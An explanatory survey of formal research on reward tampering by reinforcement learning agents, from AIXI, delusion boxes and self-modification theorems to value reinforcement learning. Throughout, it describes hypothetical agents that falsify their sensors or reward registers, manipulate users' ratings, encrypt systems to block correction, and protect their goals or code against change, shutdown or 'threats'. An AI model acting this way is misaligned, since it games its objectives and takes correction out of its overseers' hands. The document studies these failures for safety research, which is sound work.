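# Reward tampering by reinforcement learning agents: what formal analysis shows in known environments, and where it stops

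## Rewards, environments and what counts as tampering

Reward tampering occurs when a reinforcement learning agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, so that the reward no longer tracks the task its designers set. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts and receives observations and a number called the reward. Training pushes it towards actions that bring more reward. A chess agent may receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A self-driving car may receive a positive number for reaching its destination and negative numbers for traffic offences. Designers choose these numbers to represent a task. But outside a sealed simulation, the camera, program or person that produces the numbers is part of the same world the agent acts on.

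Since the 2000s, theorists have studied when an agent gains by such interference and which changes to its objective remove the gain. Most of their proofs concern an agent that already understands its environment. How far the proofs apply to real systems depends a good deal on what "understands" means.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. At each time step *t*, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s) gives the reward for being in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action,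 so each state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to predicting the future.

A policy π(a | s) is a rule for acting, giving the probability of each action in each state. Over an episode of *m* steps the agent collects the return

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

and many versions of the model multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

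Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate all this with a toy world that later work has kept returning to. On a small board of squares (a "gridworld") stand an agent, three rocks and one diamond, with a goal area in the top right corner. The agent walks from square to square and pushes the stones about, as in the warehouse puzzle Sokoban. Its reward at each step is

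Rₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the agent pushes the diamond into the goal area at step 8. It then earns 1 on every step from 8 to 20, a return of 13. If it also pushes in a rock at step 12, the rock cancels the diamond from then on and the return drops to 4. The optimal policy takes the diamond to the goal by the quickest route and leaves the rocks outside. In this plain version, no square on the board changes how rocks and diamonds count, so the agent can earn reward only by doing the task.

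In an MDP, the agent observes the whole state. A robot with one camera sees only part of it, and theorists model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent receives only an observation Oₜ = O(Sₜ), where the observation function O maps the state of the world to sensor readings. Two different states can produce the same observation, so the latest observation may not be enough for a good decision. The policy π(Aₜ | O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ) therefore depends on the entire history. In practice, the agent usually keeps a belief state, an internal summary of that history, such as a probability for each state the world might be in.

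The reward function can have the same limitation. If the reward in the gridworld came from a camera pointed at the goal area, the program would count the diamonds in the picture, which does not always match what is on the board.

### From the world to a number

The formula R(s) shows the reward as a single step, but a working system needs several, which together form the *reward process*. Sensors record something about the world. An implemented reward function, which may be a hand-written program or a learned model, turns the recordings into a number. In many systems, a user also corrects or retrains that function over time. An agent can interfere with any of these steps.

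The first example involves sensors. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The car exploits the bug to appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The program that rewards arrival works as written, but its input is false. Theorists have also studied an extreme version, the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent feed its own sensors inputs of its choosing.

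Everitt and Hutter illustrate tampering with the implemented reward function through a hypothetical automated system administrator, whose reward depends on the performance and security of the computers it manages. While inspecting a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates with its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then begins to encrypt the system so that nobody can lower it again.

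An agent can also influence the user. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy. The ratings go up, even though the user might not have endorsed this at the outset.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for agents that learn their reward function from human feedback, divides the process slightly more finely. It lists the reward model's code separately from the machine register that holds the computed reward, since an agent could overwrite the register without changing the code.

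### Observed and intended reward

Once the reward process belongs to the world, "the reward" becomes ambiguous. The *observed reward* is the number the agent actually receives. The *intended reward* is the number it would receive if the reward process measured the task the designers wanted done. Kumar and colleagues connect the two by a corruption function c. For ordinary rewards it amounts to

observed reward = c(next state, action, intended reward)

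so the reading that reaches the agent depends on the condition of the world at that moment, including the condition of the sensors, the program and the user. A standard MDP is the special case in which c passes the intended reward through unchanged, whatever the agent has done. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption. Ordinary simulators build it in: the score travels to the agent along a channel that no action can touch.

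For the personal assistant, they define the intended reward as the user's satisfaction according to the idealised preferences the user had before any manipulation. This definition is clear but gives no way to measure that satisfaction, which is why so much of the experimental work uses toy worlds, where researchers write both the intended and observed reward functions themselves. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each test environment a performance function, hidden from the agent, to check whether the agent behaved as intended. Outside a simulation, the observed reward may rise for a long time before anyone notices that the intended reward has not.

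Neither quantity shows whether the designers wanted the right thing. Kumar and colleagues assume that the specified task captures what the user prefers.

### Gaming and tampering

An agent can also collect reward it should not have while the reward process stays intact. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces a result from Atari games, in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the actual game plummeted. This is *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to misspecification of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

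Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game. An agent that used the bug to write itself a higher score would be tampering, because it would have altered the scoring itself. Everitt and Hutter describe a tampering agent as one that changes its objective to match the world, instead of changing the world to match its objective as an agent normally does.

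Reward gaming and reward tampering need different remedies. A more accurate reward function removes an opportunity for gaming, but it doesn't stop an agent that can replace the function. Designers can make tampering harder by securing the hardware, the software and the channel through which feedback arrives. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such protection will hold indefinitely as agents grow more capable, and look instead for objectives under which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

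Everitt and Hutter count a change as tampering only if the agent itself causes it. It is not tampering when a user rewrites the reward function halfway through an episode to correct the agent, or when a hardware fault scrambles the function.

The line between gaming and tampering is less firm than these examples suggest. An agent that covers a camera leaves the reward function untouched, so Everitt and Hutter treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the agent exploits the function by falsifying its input. They count an agent as tampering with its input if it changes the relation between the world and the sensor reading beyond the range the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records but stays within that range, while a robot that tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens goes outside it. The two cases are distinguished by what the designers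 meant the camera to do, rather than by any physical difference.

Tampering is even harder to classify when rewards come from human feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback (2024)* examines language models that learn to manipulate users into giving better ratings. It calls this "feedback gaming" because the models exploited a misspecification in the users' ratings, while "tampering" better fits deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in the users' values. Mathematically, as the paper's appendix notes, the behaviour could also be described as modifying the users' reward function. Kumar and colleagues also find tampering hard to define precisely, even though intuitions are clear in particular cases.

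An MDP on its own does not distinguish tampering with the reward from earning it as intended. Suppose the full state of the world has two components, an ordinary state s (the positions of the agent, rocks and diamond) and a setting θ of the program that computes the reward. The observed reward R(s; θ) is then an ordinary function of the full state (s, θ). A policy that changes θ to a setting that gives more reward can be optimal in the textbook sense, and nothing in the formalism marks it as a failure. Someone has to specify that θ belongs to the reward process, and what that process was for.

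### Three meanings of "known environment"

When a theorem assumes a known environment, it may be assuming any of three things, and they do not come as a package.

Calling an environment "known" most often means that the agent knows its transition function. Such an agent can work out the consequences of a plan without trying it, as a chess program can, though finding the best plan may still be very hard. In an unknown environment, the transition function depends on hidden parameters, and the agent starts with a prior probability distribution over them and updates it with experience. The best action then depends on the whole history, even if the agent can observe the state completely, because past states and rewards are evidence about how the environment works. Everitt and Hutter mostly assume a known transition function, and call the extension to unknown ones "usually straightforward".

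A separate question is whether the agent can find out what reward any state would give without visiting it. Everitt and Hutter call this query access to the reward function. In the gridworld, it means giving the agent the reward formula. An agent could have the formula without knowing how the stones move, or it could know how they move but have to reach the goal area to learn that it gives reward. Everitt and Hutter consider query access feasible in many applications, since the reward function is usually a computer program that the agent can run on imagined states. The program must then accept the agent's own representation of the world as input. When the reward is a human rater's judgment, there is no such program, and the agent can at best query a learned model of the rater.

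The remaining sense concerns whether the designer knows which part of the world is the reward process, that is, where to draw the line between s and θ. When the reward function can change, query access depends on this knowledge, because the agent must be able to evaluate a state s under the present setting θ, and so needs to know which parts of the world make up θ. In a gridworld, the designer can mark the relevant squares. For a personal assistant, the reward process includes the rating form, the server that stores the ratings, the user's mood, and whatever the user has read that week, and it is far from obvious what else it includes.

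Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent has grasped the general structure of its environment, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most relevant aspects of reality. This argument seems reasonable for the transition function but lends much less support to the other two assumptions. A very capable agent may well work out where its reward comes from, but that doesn't help designers who needed the boundary to write down the agent's objective.

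### Incentives and behaviour

Much of the formal work asks what an optimal policy would do, although nobody can compute such a policy for an environment of real-world complexity. Everitt and Hutter defend this approach by arguing that incentives give a precise theoretical indication of how agents behave in the limit of increasing capability, and that they let researchers compare agent designs before anyone knows how to build them. The optimal policy also depends only on the environment and the objective, not on the algorithm that searches for it, so researchers can prove theorems about it.

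The central concept is the *instrumental goal*, an event that the agent can cause and that raises the quantity it maximises. Theorists often identify such goals using a causal influence diagram, a graph of what an agent can affect and what its objective depends on. If tampering is an instrumental goal, an agent that keeps getting better at maximising has a reason to tamper as soon as it learns how.

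Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, stress that tampering depends on an agent's capability as well as its incentives, so a system that doesn't tamper with its reward process today may simply be unable to. The training algorithm, training data and random seed also shape what an agent does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model that designers supply and the reward function that the agent seems, from its behaviour, to be optimising. This gap can open even when the supplied reward model is correct, because provably Bayes-optimal agents, which make the best possible use of their prior and their evidence, can still explore too little to converge to the optimal policy.

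For this reason Uesato and colleagues define incentives in two ways. A *convergence incentive* concerns the policy that learning approaches in the limit, while an *update incentive* concerns the direction in which a single training step pushes the policy on average. The update incentive is easier to establish for systems that people actually train, because with neural networks one can rarely prove where learning will end up but can often analyze the average effect of one step.

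An agent with no incentive to tamper may still knock over a camera while exploring, or break its own reward function by accident. Everitt and Hutter therefore treat protecting the objective from accidents as a separate requirement from ensuring that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

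## 2003 to 2016: idealised agents that can alter their inputs or their goals

The first formal studies of reward tampering analysed which actions an agent with unlimited computing power would prefer. Nobody could build such an agent, but the assumption meant that any failure had to come from its objective or its beliefs and not from poor planning. Some studies let the agent falsify its inputs, and others let it rewrite its goals. These are separate problems, because an agent whose objective gives it nothing to gain from rewriting its goals can still gain from falsifying its inputs.

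### AIXI and the agent that knows its world

Much of this work starts from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an optimal reinforcement learning agent. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the agent outputs an action in each cycle, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Hutter treats the agent and the environment as programs running on two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machines exchange symbols over shared tapes, and each has a work tape that the other cannot access. The environment therefore cannot directly alter the agent's reasoning, but the reward reaches the agent through the same channel as its observations.

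If the agent knows the environment's program, it can calculate the total reward for every possible policy and pick the best. Hutter remarks that this unrealistic assumption makes the problem trivial. He then allows the environment to be random, with a probability distribution μ that the agent knows. He calls the agent AIμ if it maximises expected total reward under μ. AIμ's environment is therefore known in the most common sense of the term.

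AIXI has to do without μ. It considers every program q that could be producing its percepts and gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program thus starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program. After each cycle AIXI discards every program that would have produced different percepts in response to its actions. It then looks for the policy p with the highest value of

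Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

and takes that policy's next action. The sum runs over the programs that remain, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q up to some horizon.

If a computable probability distribution generates the percepts, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, but only along the path that AIXI takes. Its predictions about actions it never tries can stay wrong. Hutter gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a first action of 1 brings a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and a first action of 0 brings no reward in any cycle. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in collects the maximum. For an agent that doesn't know, either choice earns nothing in one of the two environments, and the agent can't recover once the rewards show which environment it is in. So no general learner can match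 AIμ in every environment. Hutter establishes a weaker result for AIXI, that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's time-bounded variant competes with all agents whose programs have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps, but its computing time grows as *t* · 2^*l*, which is far too slow for programs long enough to be interesting.

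AIXI's formula treats a reward as a number that arrives on the input tape, regardless of its source or what the designers intended. Some of the programs AIXI considers describe worlds in which a certain sequence of actions gives the agent control of that number. In those worlds, V is highest for policies that seize control, so AIXI will prefer such a policy once experience has left enough weight on those programs.

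### The Gödel machine and the argument for goal preservation

AIXI cannot change its own program. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that can rewrite any part of its code, provided it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary learning algorithm and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Utility is typically the expected sum of rewards over the machine's remaining lifetime. The machine executes a rewrite when the searcher proves that making it immediately gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. A rewrite may also replace the proof searcher.

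A Gödel machine may in principle also replace its utility function. Schmidhuber argues, in a passage quoted in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that it would not simply adopt one that is easier to satisfy, because it must prove that the rewrite is useful according to its *present* utility function. For example, a machine rewarded for winning chess games would have to prove that giving up this goal would earn it more of the chess reward.

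This safeguard depends on the quality of the axioms. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular memory cells contain a certain pattern, on the assumption that only external inputs can change those cells. If some program on the machine can also write to them, the machine's proofs describe a different computer from the one it runs on. If the machine can instead get the outside world to send the pattern, the axiom is true and the machine can earn the 3 points by trickery, without changing its utility function.

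Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, makes a similar argument informally and applies it to almost all advanced AI systems. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also work towards it. If the system considers changing that goal, it can foresee that its successor will pursue something else, which is a loss by its current standards. It will therefore protect its utility function from modification. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

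The argument assumes that the system can predict how the change would affect its later behaviour and that it judges the result by its present goal. Omohundro also expects almost all systems to protect the parts that measure their utility from corruption. This is plausible for a system whose goal concerns the world, since a faulty measurement would mislead it about whether it was achieving that goal, but much less plausible for an agent like AIXI, whose goal is to make the measurement itself high.

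### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined that case directly. They split the world into an inner environment, where the intended task is, and a *delusion box* that sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program *d* for the box. It then observes

o = d(oₑ)

where oₑ is what the inner environment really produced. At the start, *d* passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any short cut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward.

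Ring and Orseau consider four agents with access to the box. Like AIXI, all four weigh the computable environments by a prior and maximise expected utility. They differ in what counts as utility and in how they weigh future utility. Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as "statements" with supporting arguments, since not all of them have a rigorous proof.

The *reward-seeking agent* gets utility from the reward signal in its observations. It can program the box to replace that signal with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to a box being present, and r̄ the average reward it expects from leaving the box alone. Per step, using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if one grants the agent full reward in every world that has no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

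P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it will use the box once P exceeds two thirds. If it expects 0.9, the argument applies only when P exceeds about 91 per cent. The threshold rises because an agent that does well at its task has less to gain from the box and more to lose if the box does not exist.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. It can program the box to output the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal. If that string has length *s* and reaching the goal without the box takes *n* steps, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(s − n), if not sooner. For example, if faking the observations takes 3 steps and doing the work takes 10, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough. Because the discounting is so steep,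 even a small chance of getting the utility sooner is worth taking, so this agent needs far less evidence than the reward-seeking agent before it uses the box.

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, and with the box it can feed itself a perfectly predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau compare how many errors the agent makes before discovering that a box exists with how many it makes before identifying its exact environment. The less probable an environment was at the outset, the more errors the agent needs to identify it. The environments that contain some box are together more probable than the single true one, so the agent discovers the box first. Once environments with a box make up more than half of the remaining probability, the agent switches to its own predictable sequence and stops learning about the rest of its environment.

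The *knowledge-seeking agent* acts to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations it writes itself cannot help it distinguish one environment with a box from another, so it gains more by looking at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not consistently use the box. They argue this for a version that already fully knows the environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

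Of the agents that use the box, the reward-seeking agent can fake the reward and let the other observations through, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer can.

Based on these arguments, Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids the delusion box, but only because its sole aim is to learn, and designers usually want something else. In the gridworld with the diamond and the rocks, it would have no reason to keep the diamond in the goal area once it had learned what happens there.

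None of the learning agents initially knows that its action has two parts, one of which programs a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P has risen as high as each argument requires, but they do not show that an agent will explore that far. They also note that a Gödel machine's proof requirement would not keep an agent away from the box, because the box raises the machine's reward under its present utility function.

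### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper, nothing in the environment can damage the agents. The second half places the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. At each step, an external, infinitely fast device runs whatever code is there. The agent's action now has three parts: a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposed new version of its own code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run next. When the agent evaluates a possible future, it takes into account that this new code will choose the later actions.

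Ring and Orseau also introduce a *survival agent*, which gets utility 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can be equivalent to the survival agent. Their argument uses a simplified case with only two possible programs. The original agent sets the box to give a reward of 1, while a "simpleton" always takes the same action and sets the box to give 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Since the agent can secure its reward with one command to the box, it only has to plan how to keep its program from being replaced.

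Strictly, this holds for an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. They also require that the agent can still see the true observations, including the original reward, alongside the faked one. Otherwise, using the box would hide the threats it has to watch for.

The goal-seeking agent faces that conflict, and what it does depends on the goal. It may look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to get one. The box becomes more attractive if reaching the goal without it is dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent also has to choose between information that would help it survive and predictable inputs, because each genuine observation risks a prediction error. The knowledge-seeking agent has to protect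 its code too, since a damaged agent learns badly, but survival isn't enough because an agent with intact code can still fail to learn anything.

Their argument about the survival agent shows how a mistaken belief can last. An environment might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restore it. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent has no way to find out. Similarly, an agent that expects harm from the actions that would reveal a delusion box may never discover the box.

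### Three ways to value a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about agents that change themselves rather than their inputs. Their running example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface, submitting moves as strings and receiving a description of the board and a reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its own utility function to "return 1". From then on, the agent assigns every position the maximum utility, however badly it plays.

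In their model, each action has one part that acts on the world and another that selects the utility function uₜ₊₁ the agent will have at the next step. The agent can leave its utility function unchanged by selecting the current one again. In a parallel version, the agent selects its next policy directly. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in either version, because a policy here maps whole histories to actions, and a learning algorithm still follows a single policy. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and future utility is discounted by a factor γ.

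Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate Q(h, a), the value of taking action *a* after history *h*:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ · V(h′, πₜ₊₁) ]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the next percept, E is the expectation under the agent's beliefs, and V is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule. π is the policy being evaluated, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the agent will actually follow after the modification. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use their present function uₜ throughout. Only the realistic agent accounts for the fact that a modification changes the policy that will choose its later actions.

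A hedonistic agent has an optimal policy that rewrites its utility function to "return 1" at every step. No utility function can give more than 1 per step, so with discount factor γ, no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The rewriting policy reaches that maximum whatever happens in the world. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, which an agent that plays chess honestly could reach only by earning full reward at every step. As with Ring and Orseau's agents, the worst outcome is an agent that tries only to survive so that it can keep receiving its utility.

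An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two actions have the same effect on the world and differ only in how they modify the agent, it predicts the same percepts for both, scores them with the same function, and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions. Both actions therefore have the same value, and an optimal ignorant agent may pick either. It has no motive to damage itself or to avoid doing so. Everitt and colleagues think that designers will typically build this agent if they picture actions as affecting only the outside world. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

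They prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will also act optimally by the *original* utility function u₁. The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy in force at step *t* still acts optimally by u₁, and consider a successor that would choose a worse action after some percept e′. After all other percepts, this successor does at best as well as the original policy. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, the successor's expected value is strictly lower than the original policy's, and an optimal policy will not install it. Any successor it does install must therefore act optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

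The chess agent would thus leave its utility function alone if it used the realistic rule. It would foresee that a player content with any position wins fewer games, and it would score that future by games won. Later work on reward functions calls this way of judging the future "current-reward-function optimisation". The theorem covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

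Hibbard had already proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that *all* optimal realistic policies make only harmless changes, however they break ties. The stronger result matters for safety because the ignorant agent also has an optimal policy that leaves it unmodified, but it may follow a different one. The realistic agent can still make changes that preserve good behaviour, such as replacing its code with a faster version.

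### The price of the assumptions

All three results assume what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. Under this assumption, the utility functions depend only on what happens in the world, not on the record of modifications, and the agent's beliefs about the next percept don't depend on that record either. The assumption about utility functions is convenient for designers because they don't have to list forbidden modifications, which would be hard to do without also forbidding useful ones.

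The second half requires that nobody outside can see or react to what the agent has done to itself. An agent that can be blackmailed might serve its present goals better by rewriting itself into one that never gives in, provided the blackmailers could verify the change and stopped trying. The change of goal would then have good effects on the world, so the proof no longer rules it out. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It is harder to defend when developers inspect a system's code to decide whether to keep running it.

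The theorem also does not rule out input tampering, as Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote. In reinforcement learning the utility function is "the last reward received". A realistic agent will protect that function from change, but it may still alter the chess program to report a win after every move, because doing so scores higher under its current utility function. The reward-seeking agent with the delusion box likewise tampers with its inputs while its goal stays the same.

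Designers do not always want the agent's goal to be protected. If u₁ contains a mistake, the realistic agent will resist correction. If the agent is meant to learn its utility function over time, it will prefer to modify itself to stop learning, because later changes would only make its choices worse by its initial standards. And if the designers have it explore by occasionally taking random actions, which usually lowers expected utility, it may remove that feature too.

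### When the agent's model is wrong

A wrong model can prevent an agent from tampering with its inputs but lead it to modify itself harmfully. A reward-seeking agent that doesn't know about the delusion box will not plan to use it, but this protection lasts only until the agent learns more. The realistic agent refuses a harmful change to itself because it foresees the harm, so it may make the change if it fails to foresee that harm.

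The agent in the 2016 model cannot fail in that way, because each action contains the name of the new utility function or policy and the agent knows precisely what that name stands for. A real chess program would see only a string of characters. If it believed that the string was an ordinary move, or an update that makes its search faster, it would evaluate it that way, and for that action it would be in the position of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agent this knowledge, and they say an important next step is to model an agent that learns the consequences of self-modification. They also measure performance by the utility that the agent itself expects. Their theorem therefore rules out only changes that look harmful to the agent, and how reliably the agent recognises harmful changes depends on how good its beliefs are.

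A single mistake of this kind can also be hard to undo, because after the change a realistic agent evaluates the future by its new utility function. It therefore has the same reason to preserve its new goal as it had to preserve the old one.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the 2016 model but allowed the agent small errors. They first let it choose badly, as long as the expected value of its choice is within ε of the best. Because of discounting, a loss of size δ at step *t* costs the agent only γ^(t−1) · δ when it makes its plans at step 1. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε can therefore install successors that lose up to

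ε / γ^(t−1)

at step *t*, and this bound grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the initial error is a thousandth of the greatest attainable value, 10. By step 67 the bound permits the loss of all of it. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly. But the worst case is what a guarantee has to cover.

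Errors of belief look milder. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that plans perfectly but whose predicted probabilities for the next percept may be wrong by up to ε. They prove that its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

and that self-modification doesn't make this grow over time. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.65 out of 10. For ε = 0.1 it is about 9.5, so a ten per cent error in the predictions already leaves almost nothing of the guarantee.

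This result relies on two assumptions. First, the error must stay below ε after every history and every action, including actions the agent has never tried. Experience doesn't guarantee this. As Hutter's example of the irrevocable first action shows, a learner's predictions become accurate along the path it takes but can remain badly wrong elsewhere. Second, the agent can be wrong only about percepts. Tětek and colleagues retain modification-independence, and their agent knows exactly which policy each modification will install. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover errors like the chess program's, which would arise because it can't predict what a string of characters does to the program itself.

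More fundamentally, AIXI chooses its actions on the assumption that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who interacts with the game through a screen and buttons and doesn't expect it to reach into his head. Evidence can't correct this assumption, because every program AIXI considers describes a world outside the agent. AIXI also can't represent an environment that contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, because it considers only environments that a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class.

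Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions and percepts as one sequence. They prove that, for some action sequences, its model fails to learn an extremely simple environment that repeats the agent's last action as the percept. An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so the result doesn't show how the agent would behave in practice. With a standard adjustment to its probabilities, the model does learn every deterministic environment, but whether it learns random ones is an open question. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead used a "reflective oracle" to expand AIXI's hypotheses, so that the agent belongs to the same class as the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, but it still describes an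 agent with unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

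## 2016 to 2018: learning the task when reward readings may be false

An agent that protects its goal can still falsify its reward signal if its goal is to maximize that signal. One response is to have the agent treat each reward as evidence of what its designers want, and pursue what they want instead of the reward itself. Such an agent should have no reason to falsify the evidence. Whether this works in practice depends on how the agent learns and on what it can find out about how reliable its reward readings are.

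### Reward as evidence about the task

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. ("Wireheading" is a common name for an agent's taking control of its own reward signal.) A principal, such as a chess judge, has a utility function u* that the agent does not know. The agent's action leads to a state s, the judge issues the reward u*(s), and the agent receives

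r = dₛ(u*(s))

where dₛ describes the condition of the agent's sensors in that state. Sound sensors pass the number through unchanged. If the agent has rewired them to report a win, dₛ turns every number into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B is its model of the world, which gives the probability B(s | a) that action a leads to state s and the probability B(r | s) of receiving reward r there. C is a probability distribution over the utility functions that might be u*. It also gives a second probability of reward, C(r | s), which is the total probability of the utility functions that assign r to s. After receiving r in state s, the agent discards every utility function that assigns s a different value.

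An agent that learns this way still gains from tampering. It values a state by the utility functions it will still consider possible after seeing the reward r, and all of those assign the state the value r. Its expected utility therefore equals its expected reward, and it behaves like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function u₁ that assigns −1 to a lost game, and 1/3 to a utility function u₂ that assigns +1 to it. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only u₂ fits a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent expects to become certain of u₂ and get a utility of 1.

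Everitt and Hutter remove this option by restricting the agent's actions. They call an action *consistency-preserving* if, in every state it might lead to and for every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The reward that the agent predicts from its model of the world (B) must match the reward it predicts from its beliefs about the task (C). The rewired sensor fails this test because, in the lost position, B gives probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C gives it only 1/3.

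They prove that, for actions that pass, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The reward r has dropped out. After reward r, a utility function u that fits it has probability C(u) / C(r | s). When the agent averages over the rewards it might receive, weighted by B(r | s), the two predictions cancel and the average is again C(u). The agent still learns from whatever reward arrives, but it cannot expect to push its opinion in a direction of its choosing. Losing the chess game with honest sensors is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

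Under the consistency rule, the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a toy model with 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, an agent following the rule could choose only states with accurate sensors.

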